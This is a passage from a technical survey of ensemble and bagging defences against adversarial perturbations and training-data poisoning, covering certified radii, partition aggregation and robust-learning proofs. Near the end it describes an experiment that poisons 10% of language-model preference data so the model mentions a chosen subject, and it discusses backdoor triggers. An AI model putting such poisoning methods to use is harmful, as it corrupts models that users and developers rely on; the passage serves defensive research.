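If the members are wrong on average, then by the same calculation averaging them weakens the defence. If each member gives the correct label with a probability of 0.40 under noise, averaging ten of them reduces that probability to 0.35.

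For linear members, $\sigma M/s$ is the exact distance from the input to the ensemble's decision boundary. With or without smoothing, averaging removes the weaknesses specific to individual members and leaves the one they share. Smoothing lets the defender certify the gain for nonlinear networks too, without relying on an attack to measure it.

The predicted gain depends on this model of the margin, but the ensemble's certificate doesn't. Without assuming a Gaussian distribution, Horváth and colleagues derived a lower bound on $p_A$ that rises as the variance falls, provided the mean margin is positive. A higher lower bound doesn't prove that $p_A$ rises for every ensemble and input, but their experiments support the prediction.

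### Certified accuracy of ensembles

The main CIFAR-10 experiment compared a single ResNet110 network with an ensemble of ten, at $\sigma = 0.5$, on 500 test images. The ten networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment tests averaging, not bagging. Horváth and colleagues used three training methods. Gaussian training only adds noise, consistency training also penalises disagreement between noisy copies of an image, and SmoothAdv adversarially trains the smoothed classifier. The average radius counts misclassified images as zero, and the other columns give certified accuracy in per cent.

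| Training | Members | Average radius | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 19.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 25.0 |

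Using ten networks instead of one increased the average radius by 21% with Gaussian training, but only by 7% and 3% with the two better training methods. A single network with consistency training had a larger average radius than ten networks with Gaussian training, so the training method mattered more than the vote. Better training probably leaves less variance for averaging to remove. Some of the differences are small, since 1.6 percentage points of 500 images is eight images.

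On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks trained with SmoothAdv at $\sigma = 1$ had an average certified radius of 1.065, compared with 1.011 for a single network. Three networks with consistency training reached 1.108, a record at the time, with certified accuracies of 37.2% at radius 1 and 28.6% at radius 2. Small ensembles also gave most of the available gain on CIFAR-10, where three ResNet20 networks with Gaussian training outperformed one ResNet110 while using 47% as many parameters.

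Averaging more members can raise $p_A$ itself, whereas passing more noisy copies through one network only brings the estimate of $p_A$ closer to its true value. For one example image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that going from one member to 50 would increase the expected radius by 191%, compared with 28% for using 50 times as many noisy copies. Ensembles have the greatest advantage for images near the decision boundary. When $p_A$ is already almost 1, the number of copies limits the radius.

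The ensembles in *CEAR* showed a similar pattern. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 0.25, one smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 95%, compared with 97% for both SWEEN, an earlier ensemble method, and a version of *CEAR* that combines members by geometric mean. At radius 1.5, the figures were 39%, 50% and 55%, respectively. These accuracies are far above those on CIFAR-10, so the task was probably much easier. *CEAR* reports that no single way of combining members was always best. The geometric mean worked best when predictions stayed stable under noise, and a robust weighted average did relatively better as predictions became less certain.

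### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds with a single ResNet110, and certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds. An ensemble of ten ResNet110s needs a million network passes per image, which would take about 150 seconds at the same speed. Certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take more than 17 days on one graphics card.

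Horváth and colleagues reduced this computation with two shortcuts. The first applies when the defender needs to certify only a fixed radius. It draws noisy copies in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, and stops once it can certify that radius or further copies are unlikely to help. Each stage must use a stricter confidence level, because repeated testing gives more chances of a false certificate. The second shortcut runs five ensemble members and skips the remaining five if the first five agree. Together, they made certification 67 times faster for a radius of 0.25 at $\sigma = 0.25$, and 12 times faster for a radius of 1.5 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

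Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the ImageNet table, accuracy without an attack falls from 67% to 44% as $\sigma$ rises from 0.25 to 1. On CIFAR-10, even the ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained networks labelled only 69.0% of images correctly at $\sigma = 0.5$, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network without noise. A larger $\sigma$ gives a proportionally larger radius for a given $p_A$, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$.

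Gaussian certificates are also a poor fit for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. An $\ell_2$ certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The best ensemble in Horváth and colleagues' results certified 25.0% of images at radius 1.75. Up to the small statistical risk, this is also a valid lower bound on accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but it is far below the roughly 73% accuracy of the leading adversarially trained network under AutoAttack in 2024. Much of the gap may come from converting between norms, since most perturbations of length 1.74 lie outside the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

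Researchers have since developed certificates for other threats. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists some that cover changes to a limited number of pixels, rotations and translations, and tampering with training data. Each needs noise or random transformations suited to the threat, and an $\ell_2$ certificate does not automatically cover the others.

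Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that training and sampling require. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe tens of thousands of noisy passes per input as typical. Their method replaces most of this sampling with calculations on the classifier's output probabilities and does not require training with noise. They report stronger certificates than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with nearly a tenth of the computation per image, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

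## From 2011: bagging against tampered training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training examples, not the input being classified. A spam filter that learns from the emails its users report is an easy target, because anyone can send it training data. Bagging has worked much better against poisoning than against adversarial perturbations. If each ensemble member's training sample is small enough, resampling and a majority vote provide a certificate of robustness without any added noise.

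### A spam filter and a web server

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, tested bagging against poisoned training data six years before Strauss and colleagues proposed ensembles against altered inputs. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier. An attacker usually controls only a small part of the training data, so each poisoned example must have a large effect on the classifier, and to have that effect it must differ from the ordinary examples of its class. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers.

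Their first test used a text classifier that SpamAssassin and other spam filters rely on. They trained it on the first 10,000 emails of a public collection and tested it on the other 65,419. The attacker sends spam that also contains thousands of words typical of legitimate email, for example in white text on a white background. When users report these messages, the filter learns to treat the added words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate email. Adding 2,500 such messages, a fifth of the enlarged training set, made a single classifier useless.

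The second test used a detector of malicious queries to a university web server. The detector learned what normal queries look like from 10,000 legitimate ones. To make it accept intrusions as normal, the attacker added training queries built from patterns that never occur in legitimate traffic but may occur in intrusions. This attack was so effective that Biggio and colleagues tested it only with attack queries making up at most 2% of the training data.

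Bagging made little difference without poisoning, but under attack the ensembles clearly outperformed single classifiers in both tests. The advantage was large for the spam filter when 8–10% of its training data was poisoned. Increasing the ensemble from 3 classifiers to 50 improved the spam filter further, but larger ensembles helped the intrusion detector little.

Every ensemble member trains on nearly the same proportion of poisoned emails, so these gains did not come from members that received few of them. If 10% of about 11,000 training emails are poisoned, a full-size bootstrap sample is also 10% poisoned on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. Biggio and colleagues suggested that the poison makes the members' errors more variable and that averaging removes some of this variability, which would explain why larger ensembles helped in one test and not the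 other.

Biggio and colleagues also tried weighted bagging, which estimates how densely other training examples surround each one and draws isolated examples less often. With a suitable setting, this removed the effect of the spam attack completely, but with another it did no better than ordinary bagging. They warned that very uneven weights can reduce performance even without an attack. They did not test an attacker who knew about the weighting and made the poisoned emails less conspicuous. By their argument, such emails would do less damage, but how much less is an open question.

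### How small samples give a guarantee

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned bagging into a certified defence by making the samples much smaller. Each member trains on $k$ examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the $n$ training examples. Suppose the attacker alters $r$ of the $n$ examples.

1. One draw picks an unaltered example with probability $1 - r/n$.
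2. All $k$ draws do so with probability $(1-r/n)^k$. The member's sample is then exactly what it would have been without the attack, and so is its vote.
3. The attack can therefore affect at most a share
$$q = 1 - \Big(1-\frac{r}{n}\Big)^k$$
of all the members one might train.
4. In the worst case, every affected member switches from the leading label to the runner-up. The leader loses $q$ and the runner-up gains $q$, so the lead shrinks by $2q$.

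If the leading label has a vote share of $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the prediction cannot change as long as

$$p_A - p_B > 2q .$$

If an attacker alters 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and $k = 30$, then $q$ is 4.9%, so the attacker cannot overturn a lead of more than about 10 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation for larger samples.

| Draws per member ($k$) | Members affected by 1 altered image | Lead needed | Members affected by 100 altered images | Lead needed |
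|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05% | 0.1 points | 4.9% | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 0.17% | 0.3 points | 15.4% | 30.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 3.3 points | 81.1% | impossible |
| 60,000 | 63.2% | impossible | 100% | impossible |

The last row is ordinary bagging, where $k = n$. Any training image, altered or not, appears in the samples of 63.2% of the members. To be safe from a single altered image, the winning class would need a lead of 126 points, but the maximum is 100. Raviv and Intrator's samples of $10n$ draws are even worse, because practically every member would train on the altered image.

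The argument holds for any training method because it assumes nothing about how the members learn. Jia and colleagues also proved that the bound can't be improved without such an assumption, because for any larger number of altered examples, some learning method gives the same vote shares but lets the original prediction lose or tie after the change. Ordinary bagging may well resist a few altered images in practice, as it did in the 2011 tests, but proving that it does would require knowing something about how the members learn.

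In practice, the defender trains a finite number of members and estimates the vote shares from them. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 and set their confidence bounds so that the chance of any false certificate among the 10,000 test images was at most 0.1%. Even if all 1,000 members agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is then only 98.2%, which at $k = 100$ limits the certificate to about 390 altered images.

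With $k = 100$, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% against any 100 changes to the training set, including additions and deletions. On the easier task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 13,007 training images, it was 96.95% against 50 changes. Earlier certified defences, based on differential privacy and on random changes to the training data, had a certified accuracy of zero against that many changes.

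### Partitions instead of random samples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reached a similar guarantee at about the same time by dividing the training set into separate parts. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, assigns the example to a part. One member learns from each part, and the members vote.

The hash depends only on the example, so adding or deleting an image changes only one part, and at most one member changes its vote. If the leading label has $v_A$ votes and the runner-up $v_B$, the attacker needs at least $(v_A - v_B)/2$ additions or deletions to bring them level. Replacing an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new image may land in a different part.

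This certificate has no sampling error, because the defender trains every member and counts the actual votes, but it requires training to be deterministic. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted each part before training and gave each member its own fixed random seed. Using different seeds slightly raised the accuracy of the vote in most of their experiments.

The table shows their results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The median certificate is the largest number of additions or deletions against which they could certify half of the test images.

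| Data | Members | Training images per member | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
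| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, members trained on about 20 images each are wrong half the time, but their vote labels 93.4% of digits correctly because their errors fall on different labels. On CIFAR-10, a member needs far more than a few hundred images to learn anything reliable. Even with 50 members, the vote is only 70.2% accurate, whereas the single networks in the earlier experiments, trained on all 50,000 images, reached about 80% to 95%.

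More members allow a larger certificate in principle, since the attacker has to change up to half of them. But each member gets less data, and on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. For the best ordinary accuracy, Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each member half of the training set. One poisoned example would then reach half of the ensemble, so no certificate would be possible.

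The size of the samples matters much more than whether they overlap. Levine and Feizi calculated an example with 60,000 training images, 200 of them tampered with, and 50 images per member. Independent random samples expose 15.4% of members to tampered images, and separate parts expose at most 16.7%. Levine and Feizi reported larger median certificates than Jia and colleagues on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they count a replaced image as two changes, while Jia and colleagues count it as one. A partition certificate of 448 therefore covers only 224 replacements.

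The loss of accuracy shrinks when the attacker can change labels but not images. Each member can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, this version had 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Jia and colleagues also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by starting from a network trained on ImageNet, assuming nobody had poisoned that network.

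### Later certificates

A real attacker has to choose a single poisoned training set, but these certificates treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set for each one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, solved an integer program to calculate how many predictions one poisoned set can change at once. They also replaced random sampling with a hash-based rule that controls how many members can train on each example. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the partition certificates by using each part of the data to train several members in a fixed pattern.

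Partitioning may have little room for improvement without better learners. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on the poisoning that any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the members use the most data-efficient learning method available, though a constant factor can still be large in practice.

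*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) questions the use of very many small parts. The standard certificate assumes that any change to a member's data gives the attacker control of its vote. The paper's method instead uses information about the members themselves, and for very wide networks it can calculate exactly which label changes they withstand. It covers only changed labels. When the members were robust, ensembles with few parts had stronger guarantees than ensembles with very many. Tests on single networks also suggested that partitioning does not always make full use of the robustness that the network design offers.

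*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partitioning beyond images to graphs, whose nodes and edges are not independent of one another. The proof works without independence because it requires only that tampering with one item cannot move another item to a different part.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) splits human-preference training data among an ensemble of 20 language models, which then vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). An attacker poisoned 10% of this data to make the model mention a chosen subject. For the subject "Trump", at the lower of two randomness settings, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single small model and 1.5% against the ensemble. For "Starbucks", the figures were 24.3% and 1.6%.

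The worst-case argument cannot explain this result, because poison spread over 10% of the data almost certainly reached all 20 members. Voting on each token may help because most members would have to insert the same word at the same point for the attack to succeed. However, the experiment used an existing attack, and one designed to defeat voting might work better.

### Why altered inputs are different

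Under either kind of attack, a lead of more than $2q$ is safe if the attacker can influence a share $q$ of the members. When the attack is poisoning, the defender controls $q$ by choosing the sample size. But an altered input goes to every member, so $q = 1$ regardless of how the defender divides the training data or how many members vote. No lead is large enough in that case, so any protection has to come from how the members respond to the altered input.

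Liang and Samavi's ensemble of 50 MNIST networks shows the difference between resisting tampered training data and resisting adversarial perturbations. Each network was trained on a separate set of images. If a hash function had assigned the images to these sets, a unanimous vote would have been guaranteed not to change when up to 24 training images were added or deleted. But combined adversarial perturbations aimed at just three of the networks usually defeated the vote.

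A defender can sometimes limit how many votes an altered input affects, too. If the attacker may change only a few pixels, each vote can use a different small set of pixels, so that most sets contain none of the changed ones. Levine and Feizi used this approach before they adapted it to poisoning, and on ImageNet it certified the median image against changes to 16 pixels. It fails under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where every pixel may change. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem, because a small shift of the input changes only a limited share of its noisy votes.

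In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier responds to a trigger, such as a small pattern, and later adds the trigger to an input. For an input with the trigger, as for any other, the bagging certificate guarantees that the poisoned ensemble gives the same label as an ensemble trained on clean data would. That label may still be wrong if the trigger also makes the clean ensemble misclassify the input. Rose and Oprea added Gaussian noise to bagging partly to cover such changes to the test image, which resampling alone cannot cover.

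## 2019–2026: proofs about voting over robustly trained classifiers

Voting protects against adversarial perturbations when the classifiers err on different ones. Learning theorists have studied when this happens since 2019, and two papers proved in 2026 that bagging can make it happen. Both proofs assume that every classifier correctly labels all allowed perturbations of its own training examples.

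### Learning with an attacker

The theory describes the attacker by a set $U(x)$ of all the inputs that may replace $x$. With a budget, this is every $z$ such that $\|z-x\| \le \varepsilon$, but the proofs work for any non-empty set. Labels are $+1$ and $-1$. The robust error of a classifier $h$ is the probability that a new example $(x,y)$ has an allowed perturbation that $h$ gets wrong:

$$R_U(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[h(z) \ne y]\Big].$$

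The supremum is 1 if any allowed perturbation fools $h$ and 0 otherwise. Robust error is therefore one minus robust accuracy, taken over the whole population instead of a test set.

The learner receives $n$ independent examples and a class of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture. It should output a classifier that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier's robust error is close to that of the best one in the class. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, not a perturbation.

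The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain every classifier on a line that outputs $+1$ to the right of some threshold and $-1$ to the left. This class can give a single point either label, but it cannot label the left of two points $+1$ and the right $-1$, so $d = 1$.

The dual VC dimension $d^*$ swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For thresholds on a line, it is also 1. It can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, though for many natural classes it is close to $d$.

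Given a class of classifiers, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) picks one that minimises the number of training examples with a misclassified perturbation. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the one RERM picks labels every perturbation of every training example correctly. Adversarial training is a heuristic version of RERM. It searches for misclassified perturbations with an attack that can miss some of them, and it minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors.

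### Why one classifier may not be enough

Without an attacker, minimising the training error is enough to learn any class of finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this fails for robust learning by constructing a class with VC dimension 1 for which no method that outputs a single classifier from the class can guarantee low robust error, however many examples it receives. This holds even when a classifier in the class has zero robust error.

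For a learner that sees $n$ examples, the construction works as follows.

1. Take $3n$ inputs so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Give them all the label $+1$.
2. For every choice of $n$ of these inputs, put one classifier in the class. It answers $-1$ at one perturbation of each chosen input and $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers share any of these weak points.
3. Pick $2n$ of the inputs and draw all examples from them, for training and for testing. The classifier whose weak points all belong to the other $n$ inputs has zero robust error.
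4. Let the learner see $n$ examples. At least $n$ of the inputs in use are still unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the $n$ inputs that never occur.

Every classifier the learner can pick has weak points at $n$ inputs. Even if the learner picks one with no weak points at the inputs it has seen, on average at least half of the weak points fall on inputs in use. The expected robust error is therefore at least $(n/2)/(2n)$, or 25%. From this, Montasser and colleagues showed that the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combined one such class for each sample size into a single class on which the learner fails at every $n$.

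The VC dimension is 1 because no two classifiers answer $-1$ at the same input. Shattering two inputs would require one classifier that answers $-1$ at both and another that answers $-1$ at only one of them.

The example is artificial because the class excludes the classifier that always outputs $+1$, which would be perfect. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any realistic class of neural networks has the same problem. Voting helps in this example because at most one of any three different classifiers from the class outputs $-1$ at any given perturbation, so their majority vote is always $+1$ and has zero robust error.

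### Three classifiers and three perturbations

The same thing can happen at a single input. Suppose $x$ has label $+1$ and three allowed perturbations, and each of three classifiers errs on a different perturbation.

| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Robust error at $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | $-1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | 1 |
| Classifier B | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | 1 |
| Classifier C | $+1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | 1 |
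| Majority vote | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | 0 |

An attacker can fool any one of these classifiers but not their vote, because all three receive the same perturbation. If all three erred at $z_1$ instead, each would still have a robust error of 1 at $x$, but the vote would fail too. The members' individual robust errors therefore do not determine the vote's robust error.

What matters is the largest share of members that any single perturbation fools. A vote among $N$ members $f_1,\dots,f_N$ is safe at $x$ if

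$$\sup_{z \in U(x)} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_b(z) \ne y] < \frac{1}{2}.$$

The condition is that no single perturbation fools half of the members. In the table, a single perturbation fools at most one third of them. Ordinarily trained networks tend to violate this condition because they share weaknesses, so one perturbation can fool most of them.

### From boosting to bagging

Montasser and colleagues also proved in 2019 that a majority vote can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension. They built the vote by boosting, giving more weight in each round to the perturbed inputs that earlier members got wrong. Boosting continues until every perturbation of every training example is classified correctly by at least 5/9 of the members. Because 5/9 is more than half, they can keep only about $d^*$ of the members and still have a correct majority on all of these perturbations.

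The number of examples this method needs grows with $d \times d^*$, which can be exponential in $d$. It also runs RERM on the order of $n^d$ times. With 1,000 examples and $d = 5$, that is about $10^{15}$ training runs. The 2019 paper said its method might not be practical and suggested considering bagging or other ensembles instead.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) proved an intermediate result in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*. Their learner receives the unlabelled test inputs along with the training data and achieves a robust error rate linear in $d$, but they measured the learner against a more restrictive notion of the best achievable robust error.

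In August 2026, Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that bagging needs neither the test inputs nor the exponential number of examples. The algorithm differs from Breiman's only in how it draws the samples.

1. Set the number of members $N$ to a constant multiple of $d^* + \log(1/\delta)$.
2. For each member, choose a whole number $t$ at random between $n/4$ and $n-1$.
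3. Draw $t$ examples at random, with replacement, from the first $t$ training examples.
4. Run RERM on this sample to obtain the member.
5. Return the majority vote of all $N$ members.

The theorem covers any class, any perturbation sets and any source of data for which the class achieves zero robust error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_U(\text{vote}) = O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

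The constant in the $O$ does not depend on the class, the data or the attacker. Doubling the number of training examples halves the bound. The size of the perturbation sets does not appear in the bound, but larger sets make the assumption that some classifier in the class has zero robust error less likely to hold.

The proof assumes that RERM always returns the same classifier for the same sample, so any differences among the members come from resampling, not from random initial weights. Unlike boosting, bagging lets the defender train all the members in parallel.

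### Exchanging the supremum and the expectation

Let $f_S$ be the classifier that RERM returns for a random training sample $S$ of size $n$. The expected robust error of one such classifier is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[f_S(z)\ne y]\Big],$$

and the 2019 impossibility result implies that it need not shrink as $n$ grows. Montasser bounded a similar expression in which the supremum and the expectation over $S$ trade places:

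$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)} \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbf{1}[f_S(z)\ne y]\Big].$$

When the supremum is inside the expectation over $S$, the attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing the trained classifier. Moving the supremum outside means the attacker must choose one perturbation to use against all the classifiers that training could produce. If training returns A, B or C from the table with equal probability, this change reduces the value at $x$ from 1 to 1/3.

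The exchanged expression is small because it reduces to a problem without an attacker.

1. Fix a rule $\phi$ that replaces each input $x$ with one of its allowed perturbations, $\phi(x)$, and does not depend on $S$.
2. Predicting $y$ from $\phi(x)$ is now an ordinary learning problem, with VC dimension at most $d$.
3. RERM makes no training errors on this problem, because it labels every perturbation of its training examples correctly.
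4. Ordinary learning theory then bounds its error on new examples by about $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor.
5. Since this holds for every such rule, let $\phi$ choose, for each $x$, the perturbation that fools the largest share of the possible classifiers.

That worst-case rule depends on the distribution of training samples but not on the particular sample $S$, so step 1 applies to it. The worst-case rule against a single classifier would depend on that classifier, and hence on $S$, so the argument would fail.

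Montasser avoids the logarithmic factor by using a recent bound on squared errors. Let $a(x,y)$ be the largest share of the possible classifiers that one perturbation of $x$ fools. Then, for some constant $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y)^2\big] \le c\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{P}\big[a(x,y) \ge \theta\big] \le \frac{c}{\theta^2}\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

Setting $\theta = 1/2$ shows that a vote over classifiers trained on fresh samples would fail on at most a $4cd/n$ fraction of new examples.

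### Leaving one example out

The defender has only one training set, so the proof must replace fresh samples with bootstrap samples. Montasser treats the $n$ training examples as the whole population and draws samples of size $n-1$ from them. By the bound above, for most training examples, no perturbation fools a large share of the resulting classifiers. This result doesn't yet cover new inputs, because many of those classifiers were trained on the example being perturbed.

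A sample misses a given example with probability $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is at least $1/e$, or about 37%. Classifiers that trained on the example are right at all its perturbations, so every error comes from those that missed it. At any perturbation $z$ of the example,

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{wrong at } z] = \mathbb{P}[\text{missed}]\;\mathbb{P}[\text{wrong at } z \mid \text{missed}] \ge \frac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{P}[\text{wrong at } z \mid \text{missed}].$$

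If a perturbation of a training example fools fewer than $1/(2e)$ of all the classifiers (about 18%), it fools fewer than half of those trained without that example, so a majority vote among them is correct. Because the example is effectively new to these classifiers, the bagged vote has an expected robust error of order $d/n$.

The proof requires only that a fixed share of the bootstrap samples omit any given example, whereas the certificates against poisoning required most of them to do so.

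Two further steps give the actual algorithm. The first chooses $t$ at random, which averages over ensembles trained on different initial parts of the data and turns a bound on the expected error into one that holds with probability $1-\delta$. The second replaces the vote over all possible bootstrap samples with a vote among $N$ of them. For all but a small share of new inputs, more than 75% of the full vote is correct at every perturbation. If $N$ is large enough, the sampled vote is within 12.5 percentage points of the full vote at every input simultaneously, so at least 62.5% of the sampled vote is still correct at every perturbation of those inputs.

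A few members are enough to estimate the vote share at one input. But the attacker can search all the perturbations for one where the sampled members are unrepresentative, so the estimate has to be accurate at all of them. The number of members needed for this grows with $d^*$.

### Why the number of members depends on the dual dimension

Learning without an attacker takes far fewer classifiers. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that it is enough to draw a number of bootstrap samples proportional to $\log(n/\delta)$, each 2% to 100% the size of the training set. According to Montasser, later work reduced this to a majority vote of three classifiers.

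No such reduction is possible for robust learning in general. For every $d$, Montasser constructed classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner limited to $d^*-1$ runs of RERM has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds regardless of the number of training examples and of how the learner combines the classifiers. At $d = 10$, the learner needs at least 2,047 runs.

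The case $d = 1$, where $d^* = 3$, shows why. Suppose the learner has run RERM twice and obtained classifiers A and B. The construction contains a pair of inputs with these answers:

| | Input with label $+1$ | Input with label $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Classifier B | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Every other classifier in the class | $+1$ | $-1$ |

A and B each give the same answer at both inputs, so neither helps the learner tell which input is which. The construction also scrambles the positions of such pairs, so training examples from elsewhere give almost no help. The learner can only guess, and its expected robust error is above 49%. The class is so large that the chance of either run returning the perfect classifier is below one in a thousand.

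In this construction, each perturbation fools at most one classifier, so a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class is always right, as in the earlier table. For larger $d$, a perturbation can fool up to $2^d-1$ classifiers, so the smallest number of different classifiers that guarantees a correct majority is $2(2^d-1)+1 = d^*$.

This lower bound applies to classes built to be difficult. For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is about as small as $d$, so the theorem requires far fewer members.

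### A second proof, with a different kind of resampling

In September 2026, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave an independent proof of the same bound for classes that achieve zero robust error. Its method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and never duplicates one. The idealised version runs RERM on all $2^n$ possible subsets and takes a majority vote.

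In their proof, they count the training examples that can each be perturbed so that a vote among the classifiers trained without that example is wrong. Let $q$ be this number, and for each such example fix one such perturbation, called the witness.

1. Half of all subsets omit a given one of these examples, and at least half of those produce a classifier that is wrong at its witness. Each witness therefore fools at least a quarter of all the classifiers.
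2. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce classifiers that are wrong at $q/5$ or more of the witnesses.
3. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most about $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on $q$ witnesses. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a share $1/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ of the subsets.
4. All of those subsets omit every example whose witness is wrong in that pattern, because RERM is right at all perturbations of the examples it keeps. At most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets omit so many particular examples.

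Together, the last two steps give

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$, so $q$ cannot exceed $60d$. For example, with $d = 1$ and $q = 60$, the inequality fails because the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. The expected robust error of the idealised vote is therefore at most $60d/(n+1)$.

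Hanneke and Shaeiri add most in the more realistic case, where no classifier in the class has zero robust error. Let $R^\star$ be the lowest robust error in the class. Montasser handles this case by boosting a series of bagged votes, which gives a robust error of at most

$$R^\star + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the logarithmic factor in $n$ and obtained

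$$R^\star + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^\star\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

which also improves as $R^\star$ approaches zero. For this result they replaced the majority rule. The learner averages the members' votes, then uses a held-out third of the data to choose how large a share of the votes the answer $+1$ needs. A fixed threshold of one half would discard the information about how close each vote was.

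These bounds match the best possible ones for learning without an attacker, up to constants. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning is statistically no harder than ordinary learning in the worst case over data sources. But $R^\star$ is a robust error, and it can be far higher than the best error on unaltered inputs. Robust learning can also be harder for particular data sources. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, where ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples but robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

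The next table compares the three methods when the class achieves zero robust error. It omits constants, and for 2019 also logarithmic factors.

| | 2019 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Boosting | Bootstrap samples from random prefixes | Each example kept with probability 1/2 |
| Robust error | $(d\,d^*+\log(1/\delta))/n$ | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ |
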